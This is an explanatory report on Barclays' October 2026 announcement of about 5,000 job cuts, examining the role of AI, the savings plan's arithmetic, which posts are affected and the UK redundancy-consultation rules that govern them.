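# Barclays' 5,000 job cuts of October 2026 and the part played by AI

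## What Barclays announced on 22 October 2026

On Thursday 22 October 2026 the British bank Barclays announced that it would cut about 5,000 of its 93,000 or so jobs worldwide by the end of the year. It announced the cuts alongside its results for the third quarter (July to September), in which pre-tax profit rose 12% to £2.3 billion. According to *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (Reuters, in Business Standard, 2026), the bank is using technology such as artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce its fixed costs and improve returns. AI was one of several reasons for the cuts, and it is hard to tell from outside how large a part it played.

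### The bank and its executives

Barclays has its headquarters at Canary Wharf in London and belongs to the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. It reports its business in five divisions, which appear by name in TipRanks' *Barclays reports Q3 EPS 10.4p vs 10.7p last year*, a summary of the results for the third quarter of 2025:

- Barclays UK, the high-street bank, which also took over the banking business of the supermarket chain Tesco
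- Barclays UK Corporate Bank, which lends to British companies and holds their deposits
- Barclays Private Bank and Wealth Management, for rich clients
- Barclays Investment Bank, which trades shares, bonds and currencies and advises companies on deals
- Barclays US Consumer Bank, which issues credit cards in the United States, including cards under the General Motors brand

*Barclays to axe 5,000 jobs in 2026 after banking on AI savings*, a report in the London business paper City AM (Norman, 2026), quotes the chief executive as saying the job cuts are "across the bank", mainly in roles that serve the rest of the business.

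That chief executive is C. S. Venkatakrishnan, known as Venkat. Anna Cross is the group finance director, though Reuters calls her the chief financial officer. Both already held their posts when they presented the bank's results two years earlier, and the script is available as *Barclays PLC Q3 2024 Results Analyst and Investor Conference Call Speech* (Venkatakrishnan and Cross, 2024). Nearly everything the public knows about the cuts comes from what they said on 22 October and the slides they presented.

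### Terms

Some of the vocabulary is the bank's own, and some comes from accounting, employment law or the wider argument about AI and jobs.

- *Full-time equivalent (FTE)*: a count of staff in which part-time posts add up into whole jobs. Two people who each work half the week make one FTE.
- *Support functions*: departments that serve the rest of the bank, such as technology, operations, finance and human resources.
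- *Attrition*: shrinking a workforce by not replacing people who leave.
- *Collective redundancy consultation*: the talks with staff representatives that UK law requires before large-scale redundancies.
- *Structural cost actions*: Barclays' name for one-off charges, such as redundancy pay, that it takes now in order to lower its costs later.
- *Gross efficiency savings*: the costs that a savings plan removes, before inflation, investment and growth add costs back. A bank can make large gross savings and still see its total costs rise.
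- *Cost-income ratio*: operating costs as a percentage of income. Lower means more efficient. TipRanks gives 63% for Barclays in the third quarter of 2025, which means that the bank spent 63p for every pound it took in.
- *Return on tangible equity (RoTE)*: annual profit for shareholders as a percentage of their capital, leaving out intangible assets such as goodwill (the part of a takeover price that exceeds the value of what the buyer got).
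- *Bank surcharge*: an extra UK tax on bank profits, on top of corporation tax.
- *AI washing*: crediting AI with job cuts that have other causes.

### The number

Barclays said in its slides that the reduction was about 5% of staff, and most of the press repeated that figure. 杨 (2026), in *巴克莱银行第三季度利润总额73.7亿英镑，不及市场预估*, a results report on the Chinese news site DoNews, gives a worldwide staff of about 93,000 at the end of 2025. Cutting 5% of that total would remove 4,650 posts, and 5,000 posts is 5.4% of it. The figures differ because both the 5,000 and the 5% are approximations.

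The figure of 93,000 staff needs checking because the DoNews report mislabels the group's £7.37 billion of quarterly income as total profit, in both the headline and the text. But the staff figure is consistent with what Barclays said earlier in the year. In AllMind's *BCS Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, a transcript of the call on the 2025 results, Venkatakrishnan thanks "over 90,000" colleagues. An error of 2,000 either way would barely change the percentage, since the cut would be 5.5% of 91,000 staff or 5.3% of 95,000.

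The unit behind the 5,000 figure is a little less certain. EconoTimes' *Barclays Expects Workforce Reduction of About 5,000 in Cost Drive* (2026) describes the cut as a reduction in the bank's "full-time workforce", which, read literally, would exclude part-time staff. The phrase is more likely a loose rendering of "full-time equivalent" (FTE), the unit large banks commonly use to report staff numbers, in which case the announcement concerns about 5,000 FTE posts. Reuters and City AM refer only to "jobs" and "roles". The distinction hardly affects the percentage, but if the figure is in FTE and some of the posts are part-time, more than 5,000 employees hold them.

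The figure of 5,000 covers jobs worldwide, not just in Britain. It counts posts, and the bank can cut a post without forcing anyone out, for instance by not replacing somebody who resigns. The number of compulsory redundancies could therefore be well below 5,000.

### The timetable

The 5,000 job cuts Barclays announced on 22 October 2026 are a total for the whole year. Some of those posts had already gone, so fewer than 5,000 remained to be cut in the ten weeks to 31 December.

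Reports differ on how many of the roles had already gone by the announcement. According to Business Standard, Cross told reporters that 1,000 had gone and that the rest would go by the end of the year, which suggests that 4,000 were still to go on 22 October. Norman dates the same 1,000 cuts to the first half of the year and places the rest in the third and fourth quarters. The third quarter ended on 30 September, three weeks before the announcement, so on Norman's account some of the other 4,000 roles may have gone over the summer, and the number remaining on 22 October could have been well below 4,000.

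The difference matters for how abrupt the cuts look:

| Reading | Posts | Period | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 after the announcement (mistaken) | 5,000 | 22 October to 31 December | 500 |
| 1,000 gone, all the rest after the announcement | 4,000 | 22 October to 31 December | 400 |
| 1,000 gone by June, the rest evenly over the second half | 4,000 | 1 July to 31 December | about 150 |
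| The first half, for comparison | 1,000 | 1 January to 30 June | about 40 |

If Barclays had cut the jobs at an even pace from July, roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 would have gone by the day of the announcement, leaving about 1,500. Nobody at Barclays has publicly said the pace was even, so the actual figures could be higher or lower.

Norman's version seems more reliable because it ties the 1,000 to a definite period. The Reuters wording is compatible with it, since Cross may have been repeating the half-year count. Barclays was probably also arranging departures between July and September, with more to follow in the autumn. EconoTimes reports £201 million of structural cost actions in the third quarter and about £300 million more planned for the fourth, and such costs typically include redundancy pay. This is weak evidence about dates, though, because structural cost actions also cover other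 costs, and a company can book the charge for a redundancy well before the employee leaves.

Even spread over the full six months, the second-half cuts run at about four times the rate of the first half, which is a sharp acceleration. The phrase "5,000 jobs in two and a half months" nevertheless overstates the pace.

These counts date from 22 October, so they don't show how many of the cuts Barclays had made by December. The simplest check will be the staff total for the end of 2026. If the bank cut 5,000 posts and nothing else changed, its staff would fall from 93,000 to about 88,000. But a bank of this size usually hires in some places while it cuts in others, and occasionally buys a business along with its staff, so a total above 88,000 would not prove that the cuts had fallen short.

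### Who said what, and where

Barclays released the news in its slides, on a call with analysts and investors, and in a briefing for reporters. The information differed among the three.

The slides gave the size of the cut and its official purpose, which The News International's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as AI reshapes banking* (2026) quotes as to "structurally reduce the cost base to generate capacity for investment". That means the bank wants to spend less on running itself so that it can invest more. The wording looks authentic, since Libre Mercado's *Barclays gana un 17% más hasta septiembre* (2026) quotes the first half in Spanish, and 杨 gives the same idea in Chinese.

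Reports of the announcement differ slightly on the part AI plays. The News International attributes the cuts to both streamlining the organisation and efficiencies from AI-driven technology. 杨, describing the slides, writes that the bank is relying on AI for the streamlining as well. That would make AI the means of achieving all the cuts, while The News International's version leaves room for a large share that have nothing to do with AI, such as those from merging teams or removing a layer of managers. The News International's version fits better with what the executives went on to say aloud.

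On the analyst call, according to EconoTimes, Cross said that support functions accounted for most of the bank's actions, and she linked a fall in software developer posts to AI making developers more productive. Venkatakrishnan described AI as one part of a wider overhaul of technology and processes, calling it "the icing on the cake", a phrase several outlets repeated. The timetable came from Cross's remark to reporters, which journalists paraphrased, and this may be why its details vary.

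### How the headlines treated AI

Editors produced very different stories from the same material. The strongest version came from the technology site TechRadar, where Collins (2026), in *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs while handing work over to AI*, describes the bank as passing work directly from people to machines. The summary line under the headline goes further and describes AI as "to blame". Yet the full headline also includes Venkatakrishnan's remark about icing, which suggests a smaller role for AI.

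Business Standard's headline refers to an "AI-led cost drive", but the Reuters text beneath it is milder and presents AI as an example of the technology Barclays is using. Reuters does make one strong claim, calling the cuts among the clearest signs yet from a big bank that AI lets firms employ fewer people in jobs like software development. This judgement is Reuters' own, though it is easy to mistake for Cross's because it ends the sentence that reports her figure for support functions. Euronews' *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it turns to AI* (2026) also mentions only AI in its headline, while its summary gives the cause as "AI and other technology".

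City AM seems to have changed the focus of Norman's story between publishing it at 7.28am and updating it at 8.46am. The summary still describes only a profit that fell short of expectations, but the headline is now about jobs and AI savings.

EconoTimes, by contrast, leaves AI out of its headline but discusses it in the first sentence. *Barclays streicht nach Gewinnplus 5.000 Jobs* (2026), from the German news agency dpa-AFX, similarly has a headline about jobs, profit and a falling share price, but its opening line presents the 5,000 cuts as a consequence of the bank's growing use of AI. This is a stronger causal claim than either executive made. Libre Mercado's headline and summary attribute the cuts to costs alone.

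One report for investors left the 5,000 job cuts out of its headline. *Barclays Q3 Results Rise, To Buy Back £500 Mln Shares* (2026), an English-language report from the same German agency, dpa-AFX, led with the rise in quarterly profit. Its headline also covered the £500 million share buyback and the targets Barclays had confirmed.

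## How the savings plan works

Barclays is cutting jobs while its profits are rising, under a savings programme that began in 2024. The bank expects to save more than £1.1 billion in 2027 but expects its total costs to fall by only about £100 million that year. The results published with the announcement help explain the difference.

### The third quarter of 2026

杨 sets Barclays' main figures beside analysts' forecasts. The changes on a year earlier come from EconoTimes and, for the investment bank, from Norman.

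| | Result | Forecast | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group income | £7.37bn | £7.62bn | +3% |
| Pre-tax profit | £2.32bn | £2.44bn | +12% |
| Investment bank income | £3.13bn | £3.32bn | +1% |
| Bond, currency and commodity trading | £1.01bn | £1.28bn | −19% |
| Share trading (equities) | £1.01bn | £0.84bn | +47% |

The largest miss was in fixed income trading (bonds, currencies and commodities), which brought in about £270 million less than analysts expected. Norman attributes the fall to a difficult economy and lower client activity in rates (government bonds and interest-rate contracts) and credit (company debt). Share trading did well because the war between the United States and Iran made markets volatile and clients traded more. Venkatakrishnan said of the bond traders' quarter, "I am disappointed, and you can be sure this will get my attention," according to Business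 Standard.

Income was £250 million below forecast but profit was only £120 million below, so costs and bad-loan charges together must have been about £130 million lower than analysts expected. Lower bad-loan charges probably explain part of that, since onvista's *Barclays steigert Gewinn weniger als gedacht* (2026) reports that Barclays set aside less money for bad loans than a year earlier. The profit left for shareholders after tax rose 13% to £1.65 billion.

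The 12% rise in pre-tax profit is probably also partly due to a weak third quarter in 2025. In the *Q3 2025 Barclays Bank PLC Earnings Call*, Venkatakrishnan mentioned an additional provision for motor finance, which is money set aside to compensate customers with car loans. Profit rose by about £250 million year on year, so a sizeable provision in the earlier quarter would account for much of the increase. However, the £201 million of structural cost actions reduced profit in the 2026 quarter.

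Barclays' shares fell on the day, according to dpa-AFX, but investors were also reacting to profit that missed expectations, a bad quarter in a business where Barclays is traditionally strong, and the prospect of more charges before Christmas. The fall is therefore weak evidence of what they thought of the job cuts, which investors often welcome.

### Two targets of £2 billion

The present programme can be traced to October 2023, when Barclays told investors that it was "evaluating material structural cost actions" and that heavy charges might follow within months, according to Cyprus Mail's *Barclays signals major cost cuts as margin pressure mounts* (2023). Competition for savers' deposits was squeezing its margins, and its investment bank was having a poor year. Barclays cut 5,000 jobs in 2023, and in February 2024 it published a three-year plan to cut costs by £2 billion, according to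 Fortune (2024).

That £2 billion was a target for gross savings by the end of 2026. Barclays had aimed to save £500 million in 2025 and reached that figure a quarter early, as Edison Group's *Sparks commentary* noted. It saved £700 million over the full year, bringing the total since the start of 2024 to £1.7 billion, according to *Earnings Call Transcript*, a record of the February 2026 call with analysts. Those figures imply savings of £1.0 billion in 2024.

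With one year of the old plan still to run, Barclays set new targets in February 2026. They cover 2026 to 2028 and include a second savings target, this time of "over" £2 billion. The two plans look like this:

| | 2024–2026 plan | 2026–2028 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gross savings | about £2bn | over £2bn |
| Return on tangible equity (RoTE) | above 12% in 2026 | above 14% in 2028 |
| Payments to shareholders | at least £10bn | £15bn |

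Norman gives the savings target for 2026–2028, and Morningstar's *Barclays announces GBP500 million buyback amid "solid" first quarter* gives the RoTE targets. *Q3 2025 Barclays Bank PLC Earnings Call* has the older figure for payments to shareholders, and interactive investor's *Barclays beats Q1 forecasts despite MFS hit* has the newer one.

The first plan had delivered £1.7 billion before the second began, so hitting both targets would mean gross savings of a little over £3.7 billion across five years. Adding the two targets together gives £4 billion, but this counts 2026 twice because both plans include that year. The payments to shareholders overlap in the same way.

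EconoTimes reports that Barclays delivered "about £700 million in annual gross savings over the previous two years". This most likely means £700 million in 2025 and about the same in 2026. The figure doesn't fit a two-year total, because Barclays saved that much in 2025 alone, or an average for 2024 and 2025, which was £850 million. If so, Barclays would save £1.8 billion across 2026 and 2027, most of the new target with a year left. Either the bank expects to save much less in 2028 or it will beat its target comfortably.

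### The July signal

Barclays had signalled more cost-cutting before the October announcement. When its executives presented the half-year results in July 2026, they told analysts that they would use some of the room created by strong first-half profits "to take further cost actions later in 2026" (*Q2 2026 Barclays Bank PLC Earnings Call*). They expected this to give the bank more flexibility over its costs from 2027.

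AJ Bell's *Barclays quarterly profit beats hopes but higher costs peg back shares* reports that Barclays expected £450 million of extra costs in the second half of the year, with up to £300 million for structural cost actions and up to £150 million for changes to investment bankers' pay. Costs had already risen 8.7% in the second quarter to £4.51 billion, about £150 million more than analysts had forecast, despite £200 million of efficiency savings. The shares fell 4.2% even though profit was better than expected.

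By October, charges for structural cost actions in the second half were expected to total about £500 million, with £201 million taken in the third quarter and roughly £300 million to come in the fourth. This was well above the "up to £300 million" given in July, but the July figure covered only incremental costs, meaning costs on top of what the bank had already planned. The two figures are consistent if Barclays had already planned for around £200 million. The published figures also leave open the possibility that the programme grew over the summer.

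The timing makes sense for a management team with an annual target to hit. Barclays had promised a RoTE above 12% for 2026 and had earned 13.5% in the first quarter, so it had some room for a charge. Shareholders' profit of £1.65 billion a quarter, or £6.6 billion a year, and the RoTE of about 12.5% that analysts expected for 2026 imply tangible equity of roughly £53 billion. A £500 million charge is a little under 1% of that before tax, so it would take less than one percentage point off the year's RoTE.

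### How a charge becomes a saving

Spending money to save money is ordinary practice in a reorganisation, but the effect on the accounts is easy to misread. For a post that the bank closes through redundancy, it goes roughly like this:

1. Managers decide that the bank can do without the post, perhaps because a new system does part of the work or because two teams have merged.
2. The bank books the expected cost of the redundancy as an expense. Under international accounting rules it can do so once it has a detailed plan and has told the people affected, even if it pays them months later.
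3. The employee leaves, and the bank stops paying salary, pension contributions and employer's tax.
4. In the following year the bank has neither the salary nor the redundancy payment to find.

A hypothetical employee costs Barclays £80,000 a year and leaves at the end of October 2026 with a £60,000 redundancy payment. The bank spends about £127,000 on this employee in 2026, made up of £67,000 for ten months of pay and the redundancy payment. It spends nothing in 2027, so its costs fall by £127,000. Nearly half of that fall comes from the one-off redundancy payment, and the lasting saving is £80,000 a year.

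Closing an office or an old computer system can also mean a cost first and savings later. The bank may have to pay to end a lease early or write off software costs it has not yet recorded as expenses, but it then stops paying the rent or maintenance.

Barclays' published figures show £500 million of charges in the second half of 2026, followed by savings of more than £1.1 billion in 2027. At that rate the savings would cover the charges in under six months. A fair estimate of the payback period would be longer, because the charges are only part of what the savings cost. Barclays has also spent years replacing technology, and much of that spending went through its ordinary expenses.

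Calling these charges "one-off" may also be misleading, because a bank incurs new redundancy costs each time it reorganises. Barclays warned of such charges in 2023, took close to £300 million of them in 2025 and is taking at least £500 million in 2026.

### Why total costs barely fall

Barclays expects total costs of about £18.5 billion in 2026 and £18.4 billion in 2027. If it saved £1.1 billion and nothing else changed, its 2027 costs would be £17.4 billion. The £1.0 billion difference comes from pay rises and other inflation, investment, and the cost of doing more business.

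The same sum works for earlier years. Barclays' total costs were £17.7 billion in 2025, £1 billion more than in 2024.

| Year | Costs in the year before | Gross savings | New costs | Total costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | £16.7bn | −£0.7bn | +£1.7bn | £17.7bn |
| 2026 (forecast) | £17.7bn | −£0.7bn | +£1.5bn | £18.5bn |
| 2027 (forecast) | £18.5bn | −£1.1bn | +£1.0bn | £18.4bn |

The savings figure for 2026 depends on the interpretation of the £700 million given above, and the new costs are the amount needed to make each row add up. Nearly half of the £1 billion rise in total costs in 2025 came from buying Tesco's banking business, which Barclays will not repeat.

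Barclays has hit its savings targets while its costs kept growing. Before the new targets, it expected 2026 costs of about £17 billion on income of £30 billion, according to the investment research firm Zacks. It now expects to spend £1.5 billion more. Income has also grown, and in April the bank was forecasting about £31 billion. These round figures imply that the ratio of costs to income has risen from 57% to nearly 60%, the top of the "high-50s" range that Barclays has promised.

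The forecast for 2027 looks different without the one-off charges, provided the cost totals include them, which they very probably do. In February Barclays' executives listed structural cost actions among the drivers of total costs in 2025, and in July the bank said the new round would add to costs in the second half.

Taking £0.5 billion of charges out of the 2026 figure leaves running costs of £18.0 billion. What to take out of 2027 is a matter of guesswork, since it depends on how much reorganising the bank does that year:

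| One-off charges in 2027 | Running costs in 2026 | Running costs in 2027 | New running costs that offset the savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £18.0bn | £18.4bn | £1.5bn |
| £0.25bn, the middle of the range Barclays gave for 2025 | £18.0bn | £18.15bn | £1.25bn |

In both cases, the cost of running the bank rises in 2027. It would fall only if Barclays again took more than £0.4 billion of one-off charges. The headline total drops slightly because there are fewer of these charges. The second row seems more realistic, given the bank's record.

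These sums are rough because Barclays rounds its forecasts, so the £0.1 billion fall could be anywhere from nothing to £0.2 billion. Any structural cost actions in the first half of 2026 would bring that year's running costs below £18.0 billion and make the rise in 2027 steeper. The extra money for investment bankers' pay would have the same effect if it turns out to be a one-off.

Without the £1.1 billion of savings, and with the same new spending, Barclays' costs in 2027 would be about £19.5 billion. The bank's forecasts include these savings, but they don't show its total costs falling by £1.1 billion.

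### How much 5,000 posts can save

News reports mention the 5,000 job cuts alongside the £1.1 billion, so readers could easily assume that the cuts account for the full amount. That would mean saving £220,000 a year for each job.

That is far too much. Barclays' total costs in 2025 came to about £190,000 for each of its roughly 93,000 staff, and those costs include buildings, computers, lawyers and advertising as well as pay, so the average employee must cost much less. Most of the cuts are also in support functions, while the bank's highest earners tend to be traders and dealmakers.

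The table below tries some possible figures for the yearly cost of a post. All but the last are assumptions for illustration.

| Yearly cost per post | Saving from 5,000 posts | Share of £1.1bn |
|---|---|---|
| £60,000 | £300m | 27% |
| £90,000 | £450m | 41% |
| £120,000 | £600m | 55% |
| £190,000 (all the bank's costs, per head) | £950m | 86% |

Even in the last row, which is impossible, £150 million of the savings would have to come from elsewhere. At £60,000 to £120,000 per job, the job cuts account for about a quarter to just over half of the savings.

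That is generous, because some of the saving arrives before 2027. Barclays adds up its savings year by year towards a multi-year total, so the 2027 figure should include only what is new that year. A post cut on 1 April 2026 saves nine months of pay in 2026, leaving three months of new saving for 2027. Suppose 1,000 posts went in the first half of 2026 and 4,000 in the second, at an even pace within each half. The new saving in 2027 would then equal the yearly cost of about 3,250 posts. At £90,000 each, that is roughly £290 million, just over a quarter of the target. Long notice periods would push more of the saving into 2027 and raise that share.

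Some of the remaining savings may come from a programme that Barclays' executives have described to standardise and modernise the bank's systems and processes. A bank that replaces three systems with one pays for fewer licences, less maintenance and less data-centre space. It may also need fewer contractors, who do not usually count as employees and so would not be among the 5,000. Banks also commonly look for savings in property and suppliers. Some of the 2027 savings may also come from changes Barclays made before 2026 that take time to show in the accounts.

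Only part of the £1.1 billion comes from these job cuts, and AI accounts for only part of the cuts, so the figure does not measure how much AI saves Barclays.

### What the money is for

Barclays' slides gave investment as the purpose of the cuts, and the figures partly support that. Of the £1.1 billion of savings in 2027, about £1.0 billion goes back into costs, but some of that would only cover inflation. If the bank's running costs of £18.0 billion rose by 3.5%, about the rate of UK inflation in the autumn of 2026, the increase would be some £630 million. That would leave a few hundred million pounds for new technology and growth.

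Shareholders are the other obvious beneficiaries. *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it rolls out AI* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the bank disclosed the cuts in the same results as a new £500 million share buyback. In a buyback, a company purchases its own shares and usually cancels them, so each remaining share has a claim on more of the profit. It is a coincidence that the buyback is close in size to the second half's structural cost actions, which come to roughly £500 million. Barclays pays for buybacks with capital that it has built up from profits and does not need to keep as a safety margin, and the 5,000 job cuts will barely have begun to save money when this buyback starts.

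Lower costs lead to larger shareholder payments only gradually, by raising profit, which adds to capital. Barclays plans to pay out £15 billion over the three years to 2028, an average of £5 billion a year, so the October buyback is about a tenth of one year's payments. Staff also get a little of the benefit as shareholders. In February Venkatakrishnan announced a grant of shares worth about £500 each to nearly all employees below managing director, according to AllMind's transcript. For 90,000 people, the total would be about £45 million.

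Cost savings alone will not get Barclays to its 2028 RoTE target. Raising RoTE from 12.5% to 14% on tangible equity of £53 billion takes about £800 million more profit a year after tax. A net fall in costs of £100 million before tax would provide only a small part of that. Most of the improvement will have to come from higher income, lower bad-loan losses or a reduction in equity, which buybacks help to bring about. Savings still matter because they let the bank spend on growth without costs growing faster than income.

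Barclays also wants what its executives call an "all-weather" RoTE, meaning returns that hold up when markets turn against it. In the third quarter, for example, income from bond, currency and commodity trading was about £240 million lower than a year earlier, and only the boom in share trading covered the shortfall. A bank can pay its traders smaller bonuses after a bad year, but rents, software contracts, and salaries in technology and operations stay much the same. If Barclays replaces some of those fixed costs with investment projects, it can postpone the projects when income drops. The protection is weaker if the new spending turns out to be just as fixed as the old, which could easily happen with long contracts for software and computing power.

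## Which jobs go, where, and by what procedure

Barclays has not published a breakdown of the 5,000 posts by job, country or method of departure. Outsiders have to infer one from a few remarks by Cross and Venkatakrishnan, a line in the results document and some press reports.

Prokerala's *Barclays likely to cut about 5 pc of workforce in AI era* (2026) quotes the results document as referring to "expected technology-enabled FTE reductions", so the 5,000 cuts are counted in full-time equivalents.

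### What 60% refers to

Cross told analysts that about 60% of the bank's actions related to support functions, including fewer developers. Some outlets reported this as a share of the jobs cut. Human Resources Director's *Barclays cuts 5,000 jobs as it leans on AI to lower costs* (2026), for example, places "roughly 60% of the roles affected" in support functions, which would be 3,000 posts. EconoTimes reports the same remark but warns that the 60% describes "related actions", not a stated share of the workforce reduction.

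The distinction matters because Barclays also uses "actions" to mean spending. Its structural cost actions are charges in pounds, and if Cross meant 60% of those, the share of posts depends on how much it costs to remove each kind of post. The table below compares the average cost of removing a post outside the support functions with that of removing one inside them, on the assumption that all the money goes on redundancy.

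| Cost of removing a post outside support functions | Support posts among the 5,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much as a support post | about 2,150 | 43% |
| The same | 3,000 | 60% |
| Twice as much | 3,750 | 75% |

Branch and call-centre staff usually earn less than software developers, so if most of the other posts are in the high-street bank, the top row is closer. Including traders and dealmakers would move the estimate towards the bottom row. Part of the money also goes on things like closing offices, which makes the amount an even less reliable guide to the number of posts.

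Venkatakrishnan, quoted by Norman, called the posts "primarily related to operational and functional roles that service our business". "Primarily" should mean more than half, which suggests that 43% is too low. But his "operational" roles may include people who process payments or answer customers' calls within a division, and Cross may not have counted them as support functions. Around 3,000 support posts is a reasonable guess, though the true number could be well above or below that.

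Reports of the call mention only one occupation, developers, and give no number for them. Developers belong to technology, which is only one of the support functions, so they must be fewer than the support posts as a whole.

It is also unclear which developers Cross meant. Large banks employ some developers directly and hire others through agencies or consultancies. Ending an agency contract reduces the number of people writing software for Barclays but normally leaves the FTE count unchanged. A bank can also shrink its development teams without cutting any existing developer's job, by recruiting fewer graduates.

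### Where the cuts fall

Chief executive Venkatakrishnan said the cuts were across the bank. According to press summaries of a BBC report, they are centred on the UK retail bank, and a significant share falls in India. Those two details are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than his statement, but all three claims can be true.

Any post at Barclays has a function, a division that pays for it, and a country. The division and the country often differ, because Barclays runs large centres in Pune, Chennai and Noida whose staff do technology and back-office work for the rest of the group. These hypothetical posts show how the labels combine:

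| Post | Function | Division that pays | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments checker in Pune, working on British current accounts | Operations | Barclays UK | India |
| Developer in Cheshire, working on the mobile banking app | Technology | Barclays UK | Britain |
| Clerk in Chennai who settles share trades | Operations | Investment Bank | India |
| Adviser in a high-street branch | Customer service | Barclays UK | Britain |

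If Barclays cut the payments checker's post, reporters could correctly describe it as a support job, a UK retail banking job or a job in India. Adding up shares from different reports would therefore count the post more than once. A headline about cuts at the "UK bank" also gives little indication of how many people in Britain lose their jobs.

An earlier round of cuts was similar. In November 2023 Reuters reported that Barclays was working on plans to save up to £1 billion, which could include cutting 2,000 jobs. According to Fortune (2023), which relayed the story, the cuts would focus on back-office roles at Barclays Execution Services, the group's internal service company. It provides technology, operations and other shared work to the divisions and has staff in Britain and India.

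About a week later the trade union Unite said that Barclays would cut 900 jobs in Britain. Barclays did not give Finextra a number but attributed the changes to fewer layers of management and better technology and automation. The 900 were under a fifth of the 5,000 jobs the bank cut in 2023, but they were a single announcement, and other British jobs may have gone earlier that year.

The investment bank is also losing jobs. *Barclays to cut about 200 investment bank jobs starting next week* (Hindustan Times, 13 November 2026) reported, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, that the cuts would run across the division. A caption describes them as "adding to" the 5,000, which could mean that they are extra or that they are part of that total. If they are extra, the total is about 5,200, or 5.6% of the workforce instead of 5.4%. If they are part of the 5,000, they make up about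 4% of it, which fits Venkatakrishnan's description of cuts that reach the whole bank but fall mainly on the people who serve it.

Barclays has more staff in Britain than in any other country, and India comes second. Cuts spread evenly over the workforce would therefore remove many posts in India without any decision to single the country out, so a "significant share" there is to be expected.

### How a post disappears

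A bank can reduce its FTE count in several ways, and they differ greatly in what they mean for the people concerned.

Attrition is the gentlest way to cut jobs. Barclays has 93,000 staff. If 8% of them left voluntarily each year, about 3,700 would go in six months, close to the 4,000 posts that the bank planned to cut in the second half of 2026. At 5% a year, about 2,300 would go. Barclays would need to replace many of the leavers, such as branch staff or fraud investigators. Attrition can still account for a good part of a 5% cut, particularly in Indian technology centres, where staff have tended to change employers often.

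The bank may cut some posts by not renewing fixed-term contracts, since employees on them count towards FTE until their terms run out. Agency workers and outside contractors, like the developers above, usually do not count. When a bank outsources a department to a supplier, its FTE count falls even though the work continues and the same people may still be doing it.

Redeployment means moving someone whose post is closing into another job at the bank. By itself, this reduces headcount only if the bank would otherwise have hired someone from outside. When people leave one department, the bank can fill their jobs with staff whose posts are closing in another, which is why employers often freeze outside hiring before a reorganisation.

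The remaining jobs are cut through redundancy, which can be voluntary or compulsory. In a voluntary scheme, the bank offers a payment and staff choose whether to apply, though managers can turn down people they want to keep. In a compulsory redundancy, the bank selects who goes. British employees with at least two years' service are entitled to a statutory payment of less than £25,000, even for the longest-serving, and large banks generally pay more.

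Barclays has not disclosed how many of the 5,000 posts fall under each heading, and the breakdown cannot be worked out from its charges. The charges do show that it is paying for some departures or closures, since attrition involves no severance. The roughly £500 million of structural cost actions in the second half comes to about £125,000 for each of 4,000 posts. That could fund a generous redundancy payment for every one of those employees, or far fewer redundancies along with empty offices and discarded software.

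### The rules on collective redundancy

In Great Britain the duty to hold collective redundancy consultation comes from the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992. How long the employer must wait before dismissing anyone depends on how many employees it proposes to make redundant at one establishment within 90 days:

| Proposed redundancies at one establishment | Minimum time between the start of consultation and the first dismissal |
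|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | None under these rules |
| 20 to 99 | 30 days |
| 100 or more | 45 days |

The same periods apply to the notice the employer must give the government on form HR1. An employer that fails to send the form commits a criminal offence and risks an unlimited fine.

The thresholds are based on the number of people made redundant, but Barclays' target is in full-time equivalents (FTEs). Cutting 60 FTE posts held by 120 half-time employees would mean 120 redundancies, enough to trigger the 45-day period. People who volunteer for redundancy also count, because they are still dismissed for redundancy. People who resign do not count, and neither do fixed-term employees whose contracts run to their agreed end.

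"Establishment" broadly means the unit where an employee is assigned to work. The European Court of Justice confirmed this reading in 2015, in a case about the collapsed retailers Woolworths and Ethel Austin, so employees from shops with fewer than 20 staff lost their claim to compensation. A bank that closes ten branches with 12 staff each may therefore not trigger collective consultation, while cutting 120 posts at one operations centre does. Each legal employer's cuts also count separately. If Barclays Execution Services and the high-street bank each cut 90 posts in the same building, each faces the 30-day period, although 180 people are leaving the site.

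Consultation must cover ways to avoid the dismissals, reduce their number and soften their effects. The employer must seek agreement but doesn't have to reach it. It must also give the representatives written details, including its reasons, the number and type of jobs at risk, and how it will choose who goes. Barclays recognises Unite as a union for its British staff, so Unite's representatives should know far more than the public about any large British redundancies within the 5,000.

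An employment tribunal can order an employer that skips or cuts short the process to pay compensation, called a "protective award", to each affected employee. The Employment Rights Act 2025 doubled the maximum award from 90 to 180 days' pay from April 2026. For someone on £60,000 a year, the maximum rose from about £14,800 to £29,600. If Barclays mishandled the redundancies of 500 such employees, it could owe nearly £15 million. That is small beside the £300 million of charges it planned for the fourth quarter, but it would come on top of redundancy pay, and the bank would have saved only a few weeks.

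The 2025 Act also provides for a second trigger, which will count redundancies across an employer's whole business instead of site by site. Ministers planned to introduce it in 2027, so it does not affect this round, but it could matter for future branch closures.

These rules do not cover staff in India or the United States, which have their own laws. American federal law requires 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but cutting a couple of hundred jobs at a large office may not count as one.

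### Can the British cuts finish by year end?

If Barclays had opened consultation on 100 or more redundancies at a British site on 22 October, the day of the announcement, the 45 days would have run to 6 December. That was a Sunday, so in practice the first dismissals could have taken effect from Monday 7 December, leaving just over three weeks to meet the target.

Notice periods make the timetable tighter. The law entitles an employee to one week's notice for each full year of service, up to 12 weeks, and many contracts give more. An employer must finish genuine consultation before it issues notices of dismissal. Consultation can end before the 45 days are up, but if it takes the full period and notice is given on 7 December, an employee with 12 years' service would remain employed until 1 March 2027.

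The bank can avoid this by paying the employee for the notice period and ending the employment at once, if the contract allows it. The table counts back from a departure on 31 December 2026.

| Case | Latest start of consultation |
|---|---|
| 20 to 99 redundancies, notice paid in cash | 1 December |
| 100 or more, notice paid in cash | 16 November |
| 100 or more, 45 days of talks, then 4 weeks' notice | 19 October |
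| 100 or more, 45 days of talks, then 12 weeks' notice | 24 August |

In the last two cases, Barclays would have had to start consulting before it announced the 5,000 job cuts. It may well have done so for some posts, since its structural cost actions in the third quarter were more than double the £93 million that Prokerala reports for a year earlier.

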